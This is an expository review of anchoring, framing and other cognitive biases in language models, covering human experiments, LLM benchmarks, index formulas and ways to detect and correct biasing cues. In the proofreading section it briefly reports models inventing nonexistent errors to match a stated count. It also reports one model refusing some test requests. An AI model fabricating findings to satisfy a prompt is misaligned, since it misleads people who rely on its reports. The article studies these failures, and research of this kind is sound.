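# Detecting and correcting cognitive biases such as anchoring in large language model decisions

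## Anchoring and other cognitive biases in language models

Large language models learn to read and produce language from very large collections of text. People now use them, along with more specialised decision models, to estimate quantities, grade work, approve requests and choose between options. Irrelevant details can shift these decisions. Psychologists have studied such errors in people since the 1970s, calling them cognitive biases, and AI researchers have borrowed both the name and many of the experiments.

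In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the same shoplifting case 5,500 times to Jev 1.13.0, a model that reads a written question and returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of prose. Just before the case, the prompt gave the sum of two tossed dice. Jev then chose a prison term on a scale from 3 to 9 months. The average term was 6.25 months when the dice came to 3, 6.55 months when they came to 9, and 6.81 months when they came to 12. The effect is small compared with the 2006 experiment that this test copies, in which people's average rose from 5.28 to 7.81 months between dice sums of 3 and 9. Jev's average also fell slightly between sums of 2 and 4 before it began to rise. But with 500 answers for each sum, chance does not explain the difference.

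A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect it. Applied to a model, the phrase describes only behaviour, not a mind. "Systematic" excludes random variation, which averages out over many answers. A cue is the part of a prompt that may bias the decision. An anchor is a cue that consists of a number or an earlier verdict towards which later judgements may be pulled, and anchoring is the shift towards it. The dice sum is an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines another, an earlier score shown to a model that grades other models' work. The natural baseline for measuring a shift is the control answer, which is the model's answer to the same question without the cue. The Jev experiment has no control answer because every prompt contained a dice sum. It shows that the number mattered, but not what term Jev would have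 given without one.

### The wheel of fortune and its explanations

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in people in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked participants what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Each participant first watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the true percentage was higher or lower, and then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel showed 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel showed 65. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, so the anchoring index, which is the ratio of the second difference to the first, was 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

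An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. In the same paper, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw the sequence start with 1 and 2,250 among those who saw it start with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from there.

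Expertise does not offer much protection against anchoring. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe a study in which trial judges, with more than 15 years of experience on average, read a case file containing a prosecutor's demand. Those who saw a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who saw 12 months, even though a computer science student had played the prosecutor. Anchoring has also been replicated on a large scale. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports a project that retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and 10 replicated consistently, including anchoring and gain-loss framing.

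The cause of anchoring is much less settled. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment. On this view, a person starts from the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away from it until reaching a value that seems acceptable. Since plausible values form a range, the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that this does not explain why plausible anchors also influence estimates, since a person who starts from a plausible value has no reason to adjust.

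Their alternative, selective accessibility, attributes anchoring to memory. A person asked whether the African share is above or below 65% tests the idea that it might be 65%, and so recalls facts that fit, such as the size of the continent. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate. They cite an experiment in which people compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. Participants given the high figure were faster to recognise words linked to expensive cars, such as "Mercedes", while those given the low figure were faster to recognise words linked to cheap cars.

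Both accounts of anchoring, insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility, now face contrary evidence. If adjustment takes time, hurrying people should leave them closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. The test was weakened in at least the first study, where participants with a time limit answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. Röseler and colleagues also regard selective accessibility as falsified by other researchers' earlier experiments. Anyone who designs a correction for a language model by analogy with people is therefore relying on a theory that is contested even for humans. The adjustment account would recommend more time to think, and the selective accessibility account would recommend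 looking for facts that contradict the anchor.

### Framing, availability, bandwagon and loss aversion

Framing is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described a disease expected to kill 600 people and two programmes against it. When the sure programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When it was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22% chose it. A frame cannot be deleted from the prompt as an anchor can, because any description of the outcome is a frame. This makes a control answer harder to define, and experimenters usually compare two frames instead. Imperatrice and colleagues found that the share of Jev's answers favouring the sure option barely changed, from 100% to 97%, while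 the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble rose by about 34 percentage points under the loss wording. In a rewritten version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points.

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The cue is a vivid instance, which need not contain a number. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who remembers a friend's story about an emergency landing and asks whether flying or driving is safer. The story is true and relevant, but giving one case the weight of a statistic is an error.

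The bandwagon effect is a preference for an option because most people favour it. The cue names an answer, whereas an anchor marks a place on a scale. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested the effect by asking a model which of two texts was better and adding that "80% of people believe that System Star is better". They then repeated the question with the majority on the other side. GPT-3.5 chose the stated majority's preference both times in 52% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choice. A majority view can be evidence, but it counts as a biasing cue in this test because the experimenters made it up and reversed it between questions.

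Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is why people tend to refuse a fair bet on a coin toss. Unlike anchoring, which depends on an irrelevant detail in the prompt, loss aversion is a preference that shows in how the model trades off the outcomes. Knipper and colleagues offer a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count choosing the sure option as biased. That label is debatable, since risk aversion would lead to the same choice without giving losses extra weight.

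### Why a language model might show these patterns

The usual explanation for these biases, which Sumita and colleagues argue for, is that human biases affect what people write, and a model trained to reproduce that writing picks them up. After this first stage, called pretraining, developers normally fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and often then on human judgements of which responses are better. These later stages could add biases of their own, for instance if raters prefer answers that accept the assumptions in the user's message. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found stronger biases in models after such tuning, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5. They examined three biases: being swayed by an irrelevant third option, overvaluing guaranteed outcomes, and judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

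A later experiment suggests that fine-tuning mostly brings out biases that pretraining has already created. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in every resulting model by comparing prompts with and without the biasing element. In the anchoring test, for example, the biased prompt puts the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" before the control prompt's question about what level of resources to allocate. The models' profiles of 32 scores grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, and versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. These models are small by 2026 standards, and because the experiment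 swapped instruction data, it doesn't show how much training on human preferences contributes.

Inheritance may still be the wrong explanation for any particular bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction in all seven models tested. The others ran in reverse in every model, except for availability in Qwen3-thinking. If models simply absorbed human irrationality, all their biases should resemble human ones. Anchoring could also arise without any memory search or adjustment, because a model that continues text will tend to reuse numbers already in it.

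Evidence from inside the models also suggests that there is no single cause. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced which internal connections carry the anchor's influence in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). High and low anchors worked through largely the same connections within a model. The connections matched less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which indicates that instruction tuning changes which pathways matter most.

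Famous experiments pose a further problem because models' training data probably includes descriptions of them, so a model's answer may reflect that text. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a well-known probability puzzle that depends on seeing that two things together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Jev answered correctly all 500 times, but on a rewritten version with the same logic it was wrong all 500 times, with high confidence. The United Nations question is at least as famous. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses it on language models as a positive control, a test with a known outcome in people, but adds less familiar questions of the same form, such as ones about Asian or French-speaking member countries. That seems the right precaution.

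### How common the biases are

The broadest count comes from Knipper and colleagues, who tested 45 models on eight biases: anchoring, framing, availability, confirmation, representativeness, loss aversion (under the heading of prospect theory), and two concerning ambiguous situations and other people's character. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates, filled each in 25 ways, and phrased every result at five levels of detail. They repeated the tests at several randomness settings for 20 of the models, which brought the total to about 2.8 million responses. A program matched each free-form response to one of the answer options and marked it as biased, unbiased or unrelated.

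Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Rates for individual biases varied far more. On framing, o4-mini gave biased answers 6% of the time and Qwen2.5-1.5B 87%. Anchoring was more persistent among the least biased models, with o4-mini still giving biased answers in 28% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 21%.

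Increasing model size reduces bias up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 30.6% at 32 billion, and stayed at 30.6% at 72 billion. The paper's headline figure for the effect of size is hard to use because the abstract says that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion says they reduce it by up to 39.5%. The number also equals the gap in percentage points between the best and the worst model.

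More detail in the prompt also reduced most biases, with the largest drop, 14.9 percentage points, in availability bias. Anchoring barely changed, with between 35% and 39% of answers biased at every level of detail. Overattribution, the tendency to blame a person's character for what circumstances may explain, got worse, apparently because the extra context gave the models more material for the wrong inference. The abstract reports that it worsened by up to 8.8%, but the paper's averages show the share of unbiased or unrelated answers falling from 66.7% at the lowest level of detail to 52.3% at the middle one.

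All these percentages count answers that match the bias, without subtracting those the same model would have given without the cue, so a weak model that picks options almost at random also scores high. The newest models tested date from the spring of 2025. The figures are better evidence that susceptibility differs by model and by bias than a guide to any system in use at the end of 2026.

### A number that changes an error count

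In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) tested six newer models on a practical task, proofreading. Each model received 123 short passages, each with three to seven known language errors. One version of the prompt only asked whether the text had errors. Other versions stated an exact number of errors that was either two too low or two too high. The table gives the average difference between the reported and the true number of errors.

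| Model | No number given | Number two too low | Number two too high | Shift between low and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.24 | −1.74 | +2.00 | 3.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.27 | −1.29 | +2.00 | 3.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.16 | −1.63 | +1.98 | 3.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.86 | −1.68 | +1.85 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.15 | −2.61 | −2.40 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −2.75 | −3.03 | −2.89 | 0.14 |

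The two stated numbers differ by four, and the GPT and Claude models' answers shifted by 82% to 94% of that difference. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one genuine error when the prompt gave no number. When told to find six, it repeated that error and added five unsupported claims, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation. The Gemini models' answers barely changed, but these models also missed errors under every wording, so this is weak evidence that they resist the cue.

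Yang avoids calling this anchoring in the psychological sense, because a model may read "exactly six errors" in a prompt as an instruction to deliver six. The harm is the same for someone who relies on the count. Stating the true number can also make count-based accuracy scores exaggerate how much a model's proofreading improves. In a follow-up with 83 passages, it raised a score based on counts by 0.22 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1) but raised a score for the actual corrections by only 0.04.

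GPT-5.4 overcounted the errors by about seven when it was given no number, but by only two when it was given an inflated one, so the false cue made its count more accurate. Removing a cue restores the answer the model gives without it, which can also be wrong.

### Correcting one decision at a time

A correction, which many papers call debiasing, is any step meant to remove a cue's effect from a decision. Correcting a single decision starts with detection, which means finding a possible cue in the prompt and establishing whether it changed the answer. The most direct way to establish this is to ask the same question again without the cue. This check is needed because a suspicious number in the prompt does not always affect the answer, as the Gemini results show.

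The next step is to decide whether to correct the effect, because some numbers should influence a judgement. In an experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues recount, estate agents valued a house higher when the booklet about it gave a higher listing price. A listing price carries some information about a house, unlike a dice sum in a theft case. Removing the price because it had an effect would be a false correction, meaning a correction to a decision that was not biased.

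If correction is warranted, the options are to add a warning to the prompt, have the model reason for longer, ask for several estimates, rewrite the prompt, change the model's internal activity, or start a fresh run without the cue. Someone then has to compare the new answer with the control answer, because a model warned about a high number may overcorrect and go too low.

The alternative is to retrain the model once for all cases. This would spare users the additional runs, and where it works it needs no detector. But if Itzhak and colleagues are right that pretraining does most to shape these biases, light fine-tuning may leave much of the tendency in place, and repeating pretraining is extremely expensive. Retraining could also correct some cases while harming others. Training a model to discount numbers in its prompts would help when the number is an irrelevant dice roll but hurt when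 it is an informative listing price. Similarly, training against the human direction of a bias would worsen the bias in models that already show the reverse. Case-by-case correction can distinguish these situations if the detector is good, but with a poor detector it uses extra computation and makes sound answers worse.

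## Measuring how far a cue moved a decision

Experimenters measure a cue's effect by asking the model the same question at least twice and changing only the cue. Some compare the answer given with the cue to a control answer given without it. Others compare the answers given after a high anchor and after a low one, which makes small effects easier to see because the gap between the answers combines the effects of both anchors. To find out which anchor caused most of the gap, experimenters also need the control answer, which takes one more call to the model.

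In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 pairs of questions, with a cue in one question of each pair. There are five pairs for each of 30 biases in each of 200 management scenarios. In one anchoring pair, a marketing manager chooses an allocation for promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The version with the anchor first asks whether the allocation will be more than 87%.

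Most of the work in building such a benchmark is making sure that the two versions in a pair differ only in the cue. GPT-4o wrote the details of each scenario once, and a program copied them into both versions. For the anchoring scenarios, the researchers told GPT-4o to leave numbers out of the description, since a stray number could act as a second anchor. They gave the tested model each version in a separate call, so the cue could not affect the control answer. Because models tend to favour options by their position, the researchers also reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests. They checked 300 pairs by hand and found flaws in three.

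Real prompts are harder to split this cleanly. When a model grades work that already has a score, the prompt usually also describes the task as revising an earlier evaluation, and that alone could change the grade. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (August 2026) therefore adds a middle condition with the revision wording but without the full details of the earlier score. All of the eight models tested except Llama-3.1-8B gave reliably lower scores with the full prompt than with the plain one. The full prompt generally lowered scores more than the revision wording did. The paper attributes the remaining difference to everything the full prompt adds, not to the number alone.

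### The formulas

Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the anchoring index in 1995. It puts questions about very different quantities on one scale:

anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The answers in this formula are usually means or medians over many responses. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the answers moved as far apart as the anchors, as they would if the model copied them. The index can also fall below 0 or above 1, and a negative value means that the high anchor led to the lower answer.

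Plain differences work badly for quantities that span orders of magnitude, such as populations. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and answers of 20 and 200, the index is only 0.18, although one answer is ten times the other. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, replaces every number with its natural logarithm:

logarithmic index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

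This gives 0.50 for the same example, because a factor of ten is half of a factor of a hundred on a logarithmic scale. The formula works only for positive quantities. Jhang set the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5, so the high anchor was always 2.25 times the low one. When the prompt described the anchors as random numbers, the average index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 0.04 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. An index of 0.95 means the two estimates differ by a factor of about 2.15, while 0.04 means they differ by about 3%.

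Many decisions offer a fixed list of options instead of an open number. For these, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* uses a signed bias score:

s = k × (mean with cue − mean without cue) ÷ (n − 1)

Each mean is the position of the chosen option on a scale of n options, averaged over ten answers to that version. The largest possible shift is n − 1, so s lies between −1 and 1. The factor k is +1 if the cue is known to move people up the scale and −1 if it moves them down, so a positive s means the model shifted in the same direction as people. The magnitude of s is the size of the shift as a share of the scale, so a model that scores −0.3 depends on the irrelevant detail as much as one that scores +0.3.

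In that paper's tests of seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, anchoring averaged +0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale, and framing averaged −0.336. The test questions came from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, who tested 20 models in 2024 and found an average of +0.41 for framing. The newer paper lists several differences that could explain the change of sign, including newer models, a small selection of questions and averages over ten answers, but it cannot establish which of them matters. Because k determines the sign, a wrongly coded question would also look like a reversed bias. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the coding is worth checking whenever two studies disagree about direction.

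The two papers also use different scales. Malberg and colleagues divide the shift by the larger of the two answers in most of their tests, so a move from 10% to 20% counts as 0.50, while a move from 80% to 90% counts as 0.11. On this measure, anchoring averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. These figures are not anchoring indices and cannot be compared directly with the +0.163 above.

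The score s also cannot replace the anchoring index, because it ignores how far the anchor was from the control answer. Suppose the control answer is 80% and the anchor is 87%. A model that moves to 90%, the option nearest the anchor, has followed the anchor as far as the scale allows, but its s is only 0.1. With the same anchor, a model that moves from a control answer of 20% to 30% would also score 0.1, even though it mostly resisted the anchor.

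Both the signed average and the average magnitude can mislead if reported alone. If half the questions shift by +0.3 and half by −0.3, the signed average is 0, even though the cue changed every answer. The average magnitude can be large even when the cue has no effect, because random shifts don't cancel out once their signs are removed. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about 0, but its average magnitude was 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the real models. A magnitude is therefore informative only when compared with the magnitude that noise alone would produce.

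Another measure is the standardised effect, which is the shift divided by the spread of the scores. Using it can change which model looks worst. In the study of LLM judges, Claude-4.5-Sonnet had the largest shift in actual score, −0.706, but Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4.1 had the largest standardised effects, −0.71 and −0.67. The actual shift matters to someone whose work is being graded, while the standardised effect is more useful for judging how large the shift is compared with a model's ordinary variation.

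### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates a quantity as 190 after an anchor of 100, 250 after an anchor of 400, and 215 with no anchor. The anchors differ by 300 and the answers by 60, so the anchoring index is 60 ÷ 300 = 0.20. Comparing each anchored answer with the control answer of 215 gives the effect of each anchor. The low anchor lowered the answer by 25, or 22% of the distance from 215 to 100, and the high anchor raised it by 35, or 19% of the distance from 215 to 400.

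If a correction completely removes the high anchor's effect, the answer moves from 250 back to 215 and the error rises from 10 to 25. The model's own estimate was too low, and the high anchor happened to move it closer to the truth. Removing the low anchor's effect cuts the error from 50 to 25. Reducing bias therefore improves accuracy only when the unbiased answer is closer to the truth than the biased one.

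The table compares these results with two less successful corrections of the same answers. The last two columns average over the low and high anchors.

| Result | After low anchor | After high anchor | Anchoring index | Distance from control answer (215) | Error (true value 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 190 | 250 | 0.20 | 30 | 30 |
| Pull removed | 215 | 215 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Overshoot | 230 | 200 | −0.10 | 15 | 25 |
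| Same wrong answer both times | 300 | 300 | 0 | 85 | 60 |

The last row has a perfect anchoring index and the worst answers. A correction that makes a model ignore its prompt and repeat a fixed number would produce this pattern, and reporting only the index would make it look like a success. In the overshoot row, the average error is as low as with the pull removed, but both answers still depend on the anchor and now move away from it.

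Models can repeat fewer numbers from a problem and still give less accurate answers, so repetition alone does not show whether a change helped. Jhang gave four models probability problems and changed the answer scale from 0–100 to 0–13. When the problems stated their figures as percentages, the share of responses that repeated a number from the problem fell from 31% to under 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 percentage points.

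A low index can also result from misplaced confidence. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) links a model's susceptibility to anchors to how confident it is. A model that is confident in a wrong answer may keep that answer whatever number the prompt contains.

### When following an anchor is reasonable

An anchoring index above 0 is an error only if the anchor carries no information. The standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates shows how much weight an informative number deserves. If uncertainty is measured as variance, then

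weight on the anchor = own uncertainty ÷ (own uncertainty + anchor's uncertainty)

The best combined answer moves from one's own estimate toward the anchor by a fraction equal to the anchor's weight, so someone who follows this rule has an anchoring index equal to that weight. The weight approaches 0 when the person already knows the answer, or when the anchor comes from a dice roll and so carries no information about the answer. It approaches 1 when the person knows nothing and hears a figure from a good source. The correct value of the index therefore varies from question to question.

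Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found both extremes in one model. Because models may know famous experiments from their training data, Bose ran each one in its textbook form and again with the same structure but invented content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented the task as routine. Bose also gave the model no persona, an agreeable one or a sceptical one.

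On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index of gpt-oss-120b was exactly 0 under every combination of persona and label. On invented quantities, such as details of commodities that do not exist, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01. Bose puts the usual human index at about 0.49. Naming the experiment slightly increased the model's index, from 0.95 to 1.01 when it had no persona. Anchoring was unusual in changing so little. In a line-length task where several scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b followed them 83% of the time when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment and never when the prompt presented the task as routine.

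Bose gives equal weight to two explanations of the anchoring result. One is a severe bias that appears whenever the model lacks knowledge. The other is that using the anchor as the estimate may be sensible for an invented quantity, because the anchor is the only relevant number available. People who know something about a quantity rely partly on the anchor, but the model did not show this partial reliance. Testing for it would require questions of graded difficulty, which the study did not include. The study also tested anchoring on only one model.

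This makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found weaker anchoring in larger models and the weakest in reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Those models may be better at discounting irrelevant numbers, or they may be able to answer more of the questions from memory. In late 2026, Jhang took 30 of 50 anchoring questions from the same collection and screened for this problem. GPT-6.1 Sol and both tested settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions, so Jhang dropped their anchoring results from the confirmatory tests. An index near 0 from such a model would be little evidence of how it handles a question it cannot answer from memory.

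One way to separate bias from reasonable use of evidence is to keep the number fixed and change its source. Jhang's prompts attribute the same anchor either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. Subtracting the index for the random source from the index for the reliable one measures selectivity. A model that weighs evidence well should score above 0 when it is unsure of the answer. A score of 0 is ambiguous because a model can get it either by following every number or by knowing the answer and ignoring them all. A report therefore needs to include both indices alongside the difference.

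Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AnchorBench, around a similar distinction. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across different pathways in the prompt. Reducing the index to 0 is the right goal only for irrelevant anchors.

#### The argument that anchoring is rational

In *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues defend anchoring as rational even when the anchor is irrelevant. They model a person who starts from the anchor and improves the estimate in small steps, each of which takes time and effort. The early steps remove a lot of error and the later ones very little, so at some point another step isn't worth the time and effort. A person who stops there still has an estimate that leans towards the anchor, but has made the best use of limited resources.

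Suppose the anchor is 100 units from the best estimate, each step of adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and the effort of each step is as undesirable as 2 units of error. The first step removes 20 units and is clearly worthwhile. After eleven steps, the answer is still about 8.6 units from the best estimate, toward the anchor. The person should stop there, because a twelfth step would remove only 1.7 units, less than the 2 needed to justify the effort. If each step took less effort or the decision mattered more, it would be worth continuing for longer.

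The resource argument depends on people adjusting in this way, which the time-pressure experiments of Röseler and colleagues did not support. Anchoring disappeared in two of their four studies, which departed from the classical procedures. The argument also needs an explanation of why someone would start from a number they know is random, since starting from their own rough guess would usually take fewer steps.

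Even if the argument is right, it justifies a way of thinking and not the resulting decision. The judge's saved effort does not help a defendant whose sentence depends on a dice roll. With a language model, the user can also choose how much computation to use on further steps. When a second call costs a fraction of a cent and the decision affects a person's liberty, the same reasoning supports more correction.

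### What a claimed improvement has to show

A correction can lower one measure of bias and still leave decisions no better, or make them worse. A convincing claim needs evidence on four points:

- The gap between the answers with and without the cue has to shrink when both prompts receive the same correction. Suppose an LLM judge gives a 6 when it sees a low earlier score and a 7 when it does not. A warning lifts these grades to 7 and 8. Measured against the old control answer of 7, the bias has vanished, but the gap is still one point. A warning can raise scores in this way without closing the gap.
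- Accuracy has to improve wherever a true answer exists. If none exists, as with a prison sentence or a budget, the claim should be limited to less dependence on the cue.
- Prompts without a biasing cue must not suffer. A user rarely knows in advance which decisions are biased, so the correction will also run on many that are sound. The test set needs control prompts and prompts with informative numbers, on which a false correction would show up.
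- The model must keep its general ability. This matters most for corrections that alter its internal activity or its training, since these can affect unrelated tasks. The usual check is to run ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning with and without the correction.

The comparison on the first point uses the control answer as its reference, whether that answer comes from deleting the cue or from a fresh run with the cue hidden. This reference is limited because the control answer can be wrong, as it was by 25 in the worked example, and because a model asked about an invented quantity has no basis for an answer without an anchor.

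Missing answers can distort all four comparisons. In the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, had one of the lowest anchoring scores, 0.15. It also failed to choose an option in 33% of all test cases, so the low score is weak evidence of good judgement. In Bose's test of favouritism between groups, gpt-oss-120b refused up to 24% of the requests. The program did not recognise curly apostrophes, so it recorded these refusals as unreadable answers, and Bose nearly lost a main result.

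Jhang handled missing probability answers by filling in the least favourable possible values and repeating the analysis. In one hindsight test, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort showed a difference of 1.64 percentage points between two answer formats, based on 89 of 90 questions, and the interval excluded 0. With the least favourable values filled in for the missing question, the difference fell to 1.14 points and the interval included 0, so the result no longer counted as reliable.

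A reliable improvement can also be too small to matter. Jhang fixed thresholds before the formal tests began, setting the smallest interesting difference in the anchoring index at 0.10. For anchors 100 units apart, that is a 10-unit change in the gap between the answers. The right threshold depends on the decision, but a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results could make almost any change pass.

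### Counting questions instead of calls

Calls to a model are cheap, so it is easy to collect thousands of answers to a handful of questions. Malberg and colleagues spent less than $800 on testing all 20 models. But repeated answers to one question all reflect that question's peculiarities, such as its wording, its topic and how well the model knows the subject. More calls therefore give a more precise figure for that question but don't show whether other questions would give similar results.

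The arithmetic makes the limit clear. For an average shift over several questions, with the same number of calls for each,

variance of the average = (variance between questions ÷ number of questions) + (variance between calls ÷ total number of calls)

Extra calls per question reduce only the last term. Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of 0.10 between questions and 0.20 between calls. Five questions with 10 calls each then give a standard error of about 0.053. Raising this to 1,000 calls per question lowers the standard error only to 0.045, whereas 50 questions with 10 calls each lower it to 0.017. An analyst who treated the 5,000 calls from five questions as independent would report a standard error of about 0.003 and could mistake a peculiarity of those questions for a general bias.

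*The Long Road to the Same Answer* made 12,350 calls, but each of its six biases rests on five questions, so the tests for a single bias use five averages. With so few, their mean has to be about 2.8 standard errors from 0 to count as reliable, compared with about 2 in a large sample, and testing six biases at once raises that threshold further. Anchoring and framing passed. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to stick with a failing course of action, went in the opposite direction from the human bias in all seven models but did not pass. Loss aversion had the average furthest from 0, −0.586, but its 95% interval ran from −0.914 to +0.031 because results varied so much across the five questions. Testing more models would not have solved this, since every model answered the same questions.

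The 2.8 million responses that Knipper and colleagues collected came from 220 scenario templates. The number of templates is the better guide to how much evidence the study provides about model behavior in new situations. Bose recorded 41,904 calls and warns that they are not independent samples. However, the reported intervals are calculated as if the 120 to 160 answers in each condition were independent, although they come from 8 to 12 items. The contrast between an index of 0 and one above 0.90 is too large for this to matter much, but it could matter for the smaller differences between personas.

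A common remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, keeps all the answers to each one, and recalculates the average shift. After thousands of rounds, the spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on which questions the researchers chose. Jhang used 5,000 rounds, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* resamples tasks similarly. That paper's conclusions apply to the eight models it tested, since they weren't a random sample of all models.

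Bose summarises the answers to each question with a median because 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above a very small anchor. A few such answers would have dominated a mean. The study reports their frequency separately because a user could still receive one even when the median is good.

Checking one particular decision requires repeated calls. If a model gives 6 months with a cue and 5 without, a single pair of answers is not enough to separate the cue's effect from ordinary variation. Imperatrice and colleagues separated the two for one shoplifting case by collecting 500 answers for each dice sum, but a different crime or a different scale might have produced a larger shift or none.

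## Finding the biasing cue in a prompt

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the biasing cue themselves. In ordinary use, the cue is unmarked, and someone has to find it before correcting the decision. A grading prompt might contain an earlier score, a word limit and a student number, and any or none of these might shift the grade. Deleting the wrong detail could remove information the model needs.

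Some detectors, such as probes (classifiers trained on a model's internal activity), need access to that activity. Others need only the prompt and the model's output, so they also work with many commercial models.

### Reading the text and naming the bias

The method that uses the least compute is to give a model the text and a list of biases, and ask which of them the text could trigger and where. This takes one call and doesn't require running the decision. The model returns a set of labels, ideally with the passage that supports each one.

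*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, October 2026) tested this method on 50 English news articles. Two trained annotators had marked the articles for nine types of trigger, meaning passages likely to set off a particular bias in a reader. The types include claims that seem truer because the article repeats them, appeals to a majority and appeals to authority, but none of the nine involves anchoring. Whether a passage counts as a trigger can depend on whether it gives evidence. In the annotators' instructions, a nutrition expert's unsupported warning about a baby formula counts as an authority trigger, but the same expert's report of a 12% rise in adverse outcomes among 4,200 people does not.

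The scores use a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 ranges from 0, for a detector that finds nothing, to 1, for one that finds everything and raises no false alarms. The six models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. After seeing ten annotated example articles, they scored between 0.64 and 0.69 at identifying which triggers an article contained. This was close to human agreement, since the two annotators scored 0.745 against each other. The models were worse at locating the triggers. The best, Grok 4.5, scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 between the annotators.

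Even the good result is partly due to one trigger, repeated claims, which occurred in 45 of the 50 articles. A model could report that trigger every time and rarely be wrong. Without it, the models scored 0.55 to 0.60 on identifying which triggers occurred and 0.12 to 0.16 on locating them, while the annotators scored 0.64 and 0.44.

The false alarms mostly came from passages that superficially resembled a trigger. With ten examples, the models marked authority triggers in an average of 30 articles, compared with 19 in the final human labels. When the models marked an authority passage in text without any human label, it contained a term such as "expert" or "study" 59% of the time, compared with 26% for random passages of the same length. In one article with no triggers, all six models marked a sentence that merely cited a public health agency as the source of a fact.

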